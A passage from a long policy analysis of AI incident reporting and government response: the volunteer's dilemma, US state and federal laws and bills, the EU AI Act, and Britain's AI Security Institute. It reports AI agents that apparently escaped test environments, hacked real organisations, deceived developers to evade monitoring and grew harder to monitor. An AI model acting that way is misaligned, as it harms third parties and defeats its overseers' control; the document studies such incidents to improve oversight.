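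Individual volunteering also did not fall steadily as group size increased. When volunteering cost less, 31 per cent of participants volunteered in groups of three, 20 per cent in groups of 15 and 23 per cent in the group of 39. The cost made a clear difference only in the smallest groups.

Kopányi-Peuker also describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer, and the round ended as soon as somebody came forward. About 84 per cent of the groups found one, but in roughly two-thirds of those the volunteer waited until the last moments. The deadline may have pushed players to act, but it also gave them something to wait for. If the same applies to agencies, a legal time limit would often determine when they decide as well as whether they do, and a generous limit would waste the time gained from the warning.

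### The case for several recipients

In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication in government, which reformers usually treat as waste, can make an organisation more reliable than its parts, just as a second braking system protects a driver when the first one fails. If six offices receive a warning and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of acting on it, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 per cent.

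The table compares this calculation with the volunteer's dilemma, again with a cost of one fifth of the benefit.

| Number of offices | Dilemma: each office's chance of acting | Dilemma: chance that nobody acts | Independent offices at 30%: chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 49% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 | 28% | 14.5% | 12% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% | under 0.1% |

The two approaches almost agree for six offices but disagree about a single one. Landau's office acts 30 per cent of the time regardless of who else receives the warning, while a lone player in the dilemma always acts. Adding recipients therefore makes sense if the existing one is unreliable for reasons of its own, such as overwork or disbelief. MacArthur in 1950 and Meir before the night of 5 October 1973 were closer to Landau's unreliable office. They held back because they did not expect an attack, rather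 than because they expected someone else to respond.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, challenged the argument for redundancy in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites. Backups in an organisation are people who know about each other, so they are rarely independent. They may each do less because they rely on one another. A single cause can defeat all of them, and extra guards may add to the danger because one of them could be working for the thieves. An organisation that feels safer may also take bigger risks.

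A shared cause can undo most of Landau's gain. Suppose six offices depend on the same summary from an AI developer. Half of the time the summary understates the danger and nobody acts, and the other half of the time each office has a 60 per cent chance of acting. Each office still acts 30 per cent of the time overall, as before. But the chance that at least one acts drops from 88 to just under 50 per cent, and adding more offices could not raise it above 50. A government would gain much from a second recipient only if it gave that recipient separate access to the model or its logs. In June 1980 the American command posts could recognise the false missile data because they also received data directly from the sensors.

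Redundancy also raises the chance that some office will overreact to a false warning. The volunteer's dilemma leaves this out because acting always helps the group in that game. If each of six offices has a 5 per cent chance of overreacting to a false alarm, the chance that at least one does so is about 26 per cent. That risk may be acceptable when the response is to open an investigation, but it's much less acceptable when any one office could shut down a widely used system on its own. Having several offices check the evidence and one decide on the response would keep some of the benefit Landau described and reduce this risk.

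### Preparing a joint response to AI

The dilemma concerns a single decision to act, but offices face a similar problem when they prepare beforehand. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2026 conference paper, Mengesha examines the documents in which AI developers set out what dangerous abilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model. He finds that they concentrate on prevention and largely neglect what companies, governments and infrastructure operators should do together if prevention fails.

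His explanation is that preparing a joint response benefits society as a whole, while the burden falls on whoever slows development, limits a release or pays for staff on standby. Everyone therefore has a reason to leave it to others. Companies that publish exactly what would make them stop also have less flexibility in dealing with regulators and competitors. He draws on climate experiments in which players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Nobody knows exactly where the equivalent thresholds for AI are.

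According to Mengesha, there is "no agreed escalation path", and the main actors do not know how the others would respond to warnings they receive. He proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans in advance, each stating a trigger, the action to be taken and the resources to support it. A public authority would compare the plans to find gaps. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

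This is a theoretical argument supported by examples from other fields, and nobody has yet tested the register on AI. Mengesha acknowledges that the authority could choose the wrong scenarios, that filers could describe responses they have no intention or capacity to carry out, and that having a plan could create false confidence. Still, the proposal offers an alternative to a mandated decision-maker, because he suggests that openness about plans, without a legal commitment, may be enough to improve coordination substantially. In the volunteer's dilemma, players who know what the others intend can settle on one of the better equilibria without anyone appointing a volunteer. However, a register would not help much if every plan left the lead to another office.

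### What officials did in an exercise

Government exercises come closer to the real problem than games with students because the participants are the people who would have to respond. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes a three-day simulation of a large cyberattack that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran in April 2024. More than 2,200 people took part, from 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states, over 100 companies and 11 partner countries. In the scenario, attackers got into poorly configured cloud services, and food and agriculture suffered most.

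Participants found the arrangements for coordinating federal roles "not well understood", even though a presidential directive had already clearly assigned those roles. It made CISA the lead agency for helping victims, the FBI for investigating the attackers, and a centre under the director of national intelligence for intelligence support. Victims might have to report the same incident to several agencies through different systems, and were unsure whom to tell at which stage and what they would get in return. Most shared information with CISA without knowing what the government would do with it. The agencies responsible for individual sectors mostly lacked the knowledge and resources to coordinate a technical response. Foreign partners had no single contact within CISA.

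Participants also had difficulty deciding how serious the attack was. CISA and its partner agencies rated it "high", although some agencies lacked the resources to contribute to the rating. A group at the National Security Council then thought an attack of this size should realistically count as "severe". It recommended setting up a special coordination group, but the exercise ended too early to show that group fully at work. The simulation therefore gives little evidence of whether the government would have made a decision in time.

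These findings come from observers, questionnaires and discussions afterwards, with no comparison group. CISA also wrote the report that describes a preference for a single point of contact, with CISA as the obvious choice. The report describes victims who did not know whom to tell and agencies that lacked the means to help. These problems correspond to the first two parts of the four-part test, being told and being empowered. They differ somewhat from the problem Darley and Latané found, since CISA does not describe agencies that held back because they expected others to act. Appointing a single recipient would address the first problem, but the second would remain until the agency also had the staff and expertise it needed.

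*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three hypothetical emergencies on paper: a system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, some of the company's employees are worried but do not know whom to contact in government. The recommendations include a unit to alert national security advisers, a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies, and regular drills. Because no officials took part, the paper shows where confusion could arise but not how often it does. A more direct test would be to ask officials in several agencies, separately, which office would lead in each emergency, and see whether their answers match.

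### From students to agencies

Some differences between the experiments and government would probably weaken the effect. Darley and Latané prevented their witnesses from communicating and suggested that contact might have counteracted the diffusion of responsibility. Government agencies can contact each other, and many of their officials know one another. But contact can spread calm as well as urgency, as it did in Fischer's experiment when the participant sat next to someone who shrugged.

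Legal duties could change the result more. Suppose the law imposes a penalty f on any office that receives a warning and does nothing. An office now gets at most b − f by waiting and b − c by acting. Whenever the penalty is larger than the cost of acting, the office does better to act, no matter how many others have received the same warning. A duty to reach and record a decision requires less than a duty to act, so a much smaller penalty should be enough to enforce it. These conclusions rest only on arithmetic. Neither Darley and Latané nor the economists compared a group in which one participant was made responsible for responding with a group in which nobody was, which is the comparison most relevant to a mandated decision-maker.

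The games also assume that any one player can solve the problem alone. That may be true of a developer that can switch off its own model. It is much less likely if a stolen model is already running on servers in several countries, where police, cloud companies and foreign governments would all have to act. Making one office responsible helps in that case only if it can also direct the others, a power Richard Clarke lacked in 2001.

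## United States law and guidance: who is told and who can act

By October 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws, federal agencies had issued voluntary guidance, and members of Congress had introduced several bills. Each of these measures specifies who should be told about a danger, but the powers that could stop a model mostly belong to other offices, under laws older than frontier AI.

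### What the states require developers to report

California's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became final in March 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Illinois's governor has signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Illinois law requires large developers to register from January 2027, and to publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors from 2028.

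The three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws also share a concept of catastrophic risk, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that California and New York define it identically. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

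Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

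Deception of this kind is the only incident developers must report even if nobody has been harmed. If an intruder copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, these laws do not require the developer to tell the state. The employee who finds that a model has left its test environment would have to ask whether the model deceived anyone and whether the episode makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the model got out through a badly configured network, her company would probably not have to report it.

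California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell "an authority" within 24 hours. The laws mention law enforcement and public safety agencies, but the developer has to work out which one is appropriate. A company in a hurry could therefore be as unsure whom to tell as the victims in the Cyber Storm exercise were. Even 24 hours may be too long. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a federal workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

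### What the states do with a report

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In Illinois, developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

All of these offices must review the reports they receive from developers, but none has to finish by a set date or reach a conclusion. California and Illinois let their offices pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may inform other government bodies at its discretion, and must at least consider telling the state's attorney general. None of the laws expressly lets these offices make a developer withdraw a model or stop training it, although New York's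 office can issue regulations and might use them to tighten the rules.

The attorneys general have indirect power over developers through penalties. In New York and Illinois they can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about its safety practices or breaks its own published framework. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The state can therefore sue a company that promised to hold back any model above a certain threshold and then released one anyway. But $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a company starts to count as large, and paying it would not take the model off the market. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties do not apply to them.

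New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so this requirement does not stop a developer from operating a dangerous model. In Illinois, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

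It would be hard for outsiders to judge how well an office had handled a report, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. SB 53 permits California's office to share the reports with legislators and the governor but does not require it to, although CalMatters (2025) reported that they will see them, perhaps with trade secrets removed. Each state's office must send the governor and legislators an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Legislators could learn how many incidents an office reviewed from its annual report, but the office need not explain what it did about them.

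Large developers must send the states summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In New York and Illinois, developers must do this every three months unless they and the office agree on another schedule. The summaries should arrive before any harm and could give the states strategic warning, but the offices do not have to respond.

Laws in California and Illinois come close to an act-or-explain rule, under which whoever receives a warning must act on it or give reasons for not acting. Both laws place these duties on large developers. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger anonymously through an internal channel. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly.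 An employee whose managers disagreed with her would at least learn that they had considered her report. Both laws also protect her if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority, but she has no right to an update from them.

Federal law could later replace part of this system. California and New York would each let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting standard, once the state has designated one. Unlike California, New York would still require a copy of any incident report. The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

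### The federal key practices

On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NSA, the National Security Agency, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect government networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the executive branch's official term for artificial intelligence since 29 September 2026, and it does not imply a system more capable than people. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the guidance follows a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

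The guidance officially defines control incidents and near misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act, so an outsider hijacking an agent with hidden commands is not primarily a control incident.

These definitions require neither injury nor deception, so the employee's discovery would count even if the model had affected nobody outside the company. The federal definition covers far more than the state laws do, but reporting under it is voluntary, while the state laws make it mandatory.

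NIST, NSA and CISA have issued ten voluntary practices for super intelligence (SI) incidents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Practice 9 is "Notify Government". According to a National Law Review article, a developer should first meet its legal obligations, which include reporting cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal testing centre formerly called CAISI, and with NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the same division between required and voluntary reporting.

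These bodies can do different things with a report:

- **CISA** can help victims and warn others. It can also order civilian federal agencies to secure their own systems, as it did in 2024, when it told them to disconnect certain Ivanti network products. It has no such power over an AI developer.
- **CAISSI** can test models, study incidents and write guidance. NIST is not a regulator, and the centre works with developers by agreement.
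- **The Super Intelligence Security Center** belongs to an agency that can direct the operators of classified and military networks. A press release from NSA (2026) urges organisations to adopt the practices, but does not explain what the center will do with the reports it receives.

The guidance leaves the main decision with the developer. The agencies advise companies to start or resume a training run only when senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident, the company should record its decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted. A company that followed this advice would have someone who is told about the risk, can stop the model and must make a decision before work resumes. However, that person would answer mainly to the company, which loses money while the model is switched off.

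The agencies also left a common scoring system for incident severity to future work. In Cyber Storm, officials disagreed about whether an attack was "high" or "severe", and a similar disagreement about an AI incident could delay any decision that depends on the rating. The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If so, a court might penalise a developer for ignoring them, but only after something had gone wrong.

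### The cyber reporting rule

The legal half of practice 9 depends largely on a rule that is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to write detailed reporting requirements. By 1 October 2026 CISA had sent its final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, and the rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). Until then, most private companies have no general legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, though CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* asks every organisation to do so.

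The rule will apply to companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, energy and finance, with exceptions for many small businesses. They will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The act lets CISA demand information from a company that it thinks has failed to report, and issue a subpoena if the company does not reply.

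CIRCIA was not designed for control incidents. The three agencies explain that information or a computer system is the target of a cyber incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. If an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into a hospital, the hospital would probably have to report the intrusion. It is less clear that the developer would have to, unless its own systems were also substantially compromised. CISA might therefore hear from the hospital, which knows what the agent damaged, before it hears from the developer, which has the agent's logs and can explain why the agent broke in. An agent that made unauthorised payments without breaking into anything might not trigger the rule at all.

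### The bills in Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June, would create a federal reporting duty. The secretary of commerce would decide which models and developers it covers. In July, the bill was before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, 2026).

Developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that any of the following had occurred:

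- A model appeared to be trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or resist being shut down.
- Somebody stole model weights, or made a credible attempt to.
- A model showed capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction.
- A model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, in a way that could have serious implications for security.
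- Only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented a serious event of these kinds.

The bill thus covers far more than the state laws, including test results, thefts and some near misses as well as incidents. It would also require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Commerce would have to inform ten members of Congress (the party leaders in both chambers and the heads of six committees) within 48 hours of receiving such a report. It would have 30 days to pass on supplemental reports. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for telling Congress about an initial report that involves no imminent or ongoing danger. A press release on Capitol Releases, a site that collects statements from Congress, says the bill closes a gap because the United States has had no formal way to learn of such failures.

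The bill requires Commerce to tell Congress, but it does not require anyone to act on the danger. The secretary "may" coordinate with other agencies to analyse reports and act on them. Commerce could investigate and require corrective action, but these powers are for enforcing the reporting duty. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, or up to $60 million over 30 days, which is many times the states' maximum for a single violation.

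To encourage companies to report, the bill would stop governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Governments could still use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce, which would receive the reports, also runs export controls, so it would already have some power to act on such a risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, announced in July, would supply the missing power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Politico's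 *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that developers would have to report incidents and build the technical means to slow down or shut off their models. CISA is part of Homeland Security, so the same department would receive reports and have the power to respond. Both accounts describe an authority to issue orders but no duty to decide whether to issue one.

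Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, proposes broader federal oversight. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, reports that the bill sets a 72-hour deadline and defines four kinds of incident, three of which require no harm. The commentary concludes that the government could see a lot but "still only act on large events".

### Powers that already exist

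Several federal agencies could restrict a model without a new law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence before a company sends certain software or technical data abroad, or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. The government's export-control directive of June 2026 drew on this body of law. For a developer with foreign staff and customers, needing a licence could be almost as disruptive as a shutdown, but it would not stop Americans from using or training the model in the United States.

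The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can order a company to stop, and can ask a federal court for an injunction while a case continues. In 2021 it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2023 it reached a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. These cases show that the FTC can act against a model itself, but both concerned past conduct towards consumers. The same law would be harder to apply to a model that no consumer has used.

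The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime and can ask courts for warrants. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked servers without first asking their owners, so it might be able to remove a runaway agent in a similar way. Prosecuting the developer would be difficult, because the main federal hacking law requires intentional access without authorisation, and in a control incident nobody told the agent to break in.

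| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Power to stop or restrict a model | Duty to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or "an authority" in 24-hour cases | None | Must review, with no date |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours as above | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or "an authority" | No express power | Must review, with no date |
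| SB 315, Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours as above | Emergency management agency and attorney general, or "an authority" | None | Both must review, with no date |
| Federal key practices | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | CAISSI and NSA's center | None over developers | None |
| CIRCIA rule (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | None over developers | None about the model |
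| Moran bill (proposed) | Dangerous behaviour or capability, theft, some near misses | 7 days, sooner if harm is imminent | Commerce, which tells Congress of the gravest cases in 48 hours | No new power | None |
| Export controls | Commerce's judgement | None | Nobody has to send Commerce a warning | Yes, over exports and sharing with foreign nationals | None |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practice | None | Nobody has to send the FTC a warning | Yes, through orders and courts | None |

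### Whether existing powers are enough

There is a reasonable case that the United States needs no new decision-maker. General powers are flexible, and nobody can predict a dangerous model's behavior well enough to write a precise rule for it. Commerce can act by letter, prosecutors can get a warrant quickly, and the FTC can go to court. In summer 2001, American commanders and embassies abroad tightened security using powers they already had. A duty to decide on every report might lead officials to decide hastily on weak evidence, or to fill in forms explaining why they did nothing.

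The table shows that developers must report to offices that cannot stop a model, while nobody has to tell the offices that can. A warning could still reach those offices. California could forward a report to Washington, and CAISI staff could call colleagues at the export-control bureau, which is in the same department. But someone would have to choose to do so. Even within the FBI, the 2001 Phoenix memo did not reach the managers to whom the agent had addressed it.

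Whether existing powers are enough also depends on the danger. If a thief tries to take a model's weights abroad, criminal law and export controls both apply, and a prompt call to the FBI might be enough. These laws fit much less well when a developer uses a dangerous model only internally, because nothing is exported, there may be no consumers to protect, and there may have been no crime. New York and Illinois will require regular summaries of the risk from internal use, but the offices that receive them have no express power to restrict the model.

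The four-part test gives a similar result for each recipient. The state offices pass the first part for a narrow set of incidents, fail the second, and meet the third only in that they must review reports. Commerce would pass the first part under the Moran bill and partly pass the second through export controls. Telling congressional leaders would make Commerce somewhat more answerable, but it would still have no duty to decide.

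An AI company's own leadership is told and can act, but its duty to decide comes mostly from voluntary guidance and its own policies.

### How offices behave

Statutes set the minimum an office must do, and officials may do much more. A governor who hears of a serious incident can call the company's chief executive, and most companies would probably listen. An office that "may" forward reports could send all of them to Washington the same day or none at all. Officials can also fail to carry out a clear duty, as the Pentagon's duty officer did in October 1979.

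The best evidence would be a record of what each office received, when it finished its review and what it did next. California's response to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is an early example. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report on incidents. That report will combine and anonymise the cases, so it may show how many reports the office reviewed but not whether any led to a decision.

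## The law in the European Union, Britain and China

In the United States, developers report to offices that cannot stop a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all member states, one body receives incident reports and can also restrict models. Britain has skilled testers, but they depend on developers' cooperation. China has a detailed emergency system, built mainly for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, which it has begun to extend to AI.

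### What providers must report in the EU

The strictest duties fall on providers (the Act's word for developers) of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office.

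Article 55 requires providers to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible ways to correct them. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

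The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does. Providers who choose to sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest must show this in some other way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
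|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider has twice as long to report a death as to report a cyber breach, so the deadlines seem to depend more on how fast a harm could spread than on how serious it is.

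Unlike the American state laws, the Code covers the theft of weights even when nobody is hurt. If the employee's model had broken into another company's computers, her employer would probably have five days to report it. If the model had tried and failed, that would be a near miss, which neither the Act nor the Code clearly requires anyone to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

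The Code also provides for some strategic warning. Providers must define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest level. This would let authorities plan a response in advance, as Zhang and colleagues note, but the authorities do not have to make such a plan.

### What an alert from the scientific panel sets off

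Independent experts can also warn the AI Office. On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 members, none of whom may work for an AI provider. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". An alert needs a majority of the members, which is 31 votes when every seat is filled.

Under the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but must first inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) is stricter. Its Article 19 requires the AI Office to evaluate each alert and decide within two weeks whether to launch measures. If it decides against them, it must close the alert. No other warning about a model, including a provider's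 own incident report, triggers a similar deadline for the Commission.

The duty is weaker than it looks:

- The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask the panel for more information, which delays the start.
- The possible measures include a simple request for information, so the AI Office could meet its deadline by sending the company some questions.
- Article 19 does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert or to tell the Board that it has done so. Other articles of the same regulation do require reasons when the AI Office refuses the panel's requests for help. EU law on good administration generally obliges officials to explain their decisions, so the panel might be able to insist on reasons anyway.

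The panel also has few ways to learn about a danger. It has no automatic right to see incident reports. A member can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider only with the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office may refuse.

The regulation provides for paying members when the AI Office has asked them to do a task. Members who draft an alert on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, since all 60 may want an alert issued, but whoever starts one has to gather the evidence and persuade 30 colleagues.

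### From questions to withdrawal

The Commission's powers increase in four steps:

1. **Article 91:** it can demand documents and information from a provider.
2. **Article 92:** it can evaluate the model itself, if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can ask for access to the model and its source code.
3. **Article 93:** it can request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
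4. **Article 101:** it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Detailed rules on evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

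A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. It could be fined for breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request to withdraw one. The Commission therefore has an effective way to enforce its requests, but it "may" take each step and is never required to. Its power is also limited to the EU market, so a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could continue to train and use it in California. By contrast, American export controls can keep a model from foreigners but not from Americans.

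The Commission answers to the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine, and to the European Parliament. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in reply to a Polish member's question that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Members of Parliament can ask about capacity, but they would find it harder to ask about an incident report they did not know existed.

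### What the Commission has done since August 2026

By 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission, before the public knew, about their agents' attacks on other organisations, according to The Financial Express. In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). About ten of the requests went to companies with the most advanced models and concerned safety, and about 20 concerned copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

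On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no qualified alert.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

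Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. She said that information requests were the first step and that an investigation could follow.

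Fourteen weeks passed between 31 July and those specific questions. If the panel had issued an alert in August, the AI Office would have had to decide on a response within two weeks, although sending the same questions would have been enough. The Commission had reasons not to move faster. It needed to establish the facts, its powers were new, and the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient. Uuk describes an open letter to the European Council, where the member states' leaders meet, from three civil society groups supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The groups urge the leaders to ensure that the Commission enforces the rules fully and follows its information requests with stronger steps, from evaluations to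 market removal and fines. They also ask the EU to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so it may not protect a company that was testing a model its customers could already use. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has no clear power over the stage when developers first see most danger signals.

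### Britain's testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test advanced models, often before release, and publish some of their findings. No law requires a developer to give AISI access, report incidents to it or wait for its results. If its testers found that a model could carry out a dangerous cyberattack, they could tell the developer and ministers but could not delay the release.

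Developers may share more with AISI because it cannot punish them, and it can tell the government what it learns without waiting for harm to occur. By Landau's argument for duplication, AISI is more useful than a regulator that reads only the company's summary, because it has its own access to the models. But a developer can refuse that access, even to a model that worries its own staff.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. By convention, the government replies to such a committee's report within two months, but AISI's testers cannot demand an answer when they report a dangerous model.

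### Who would take the call in London

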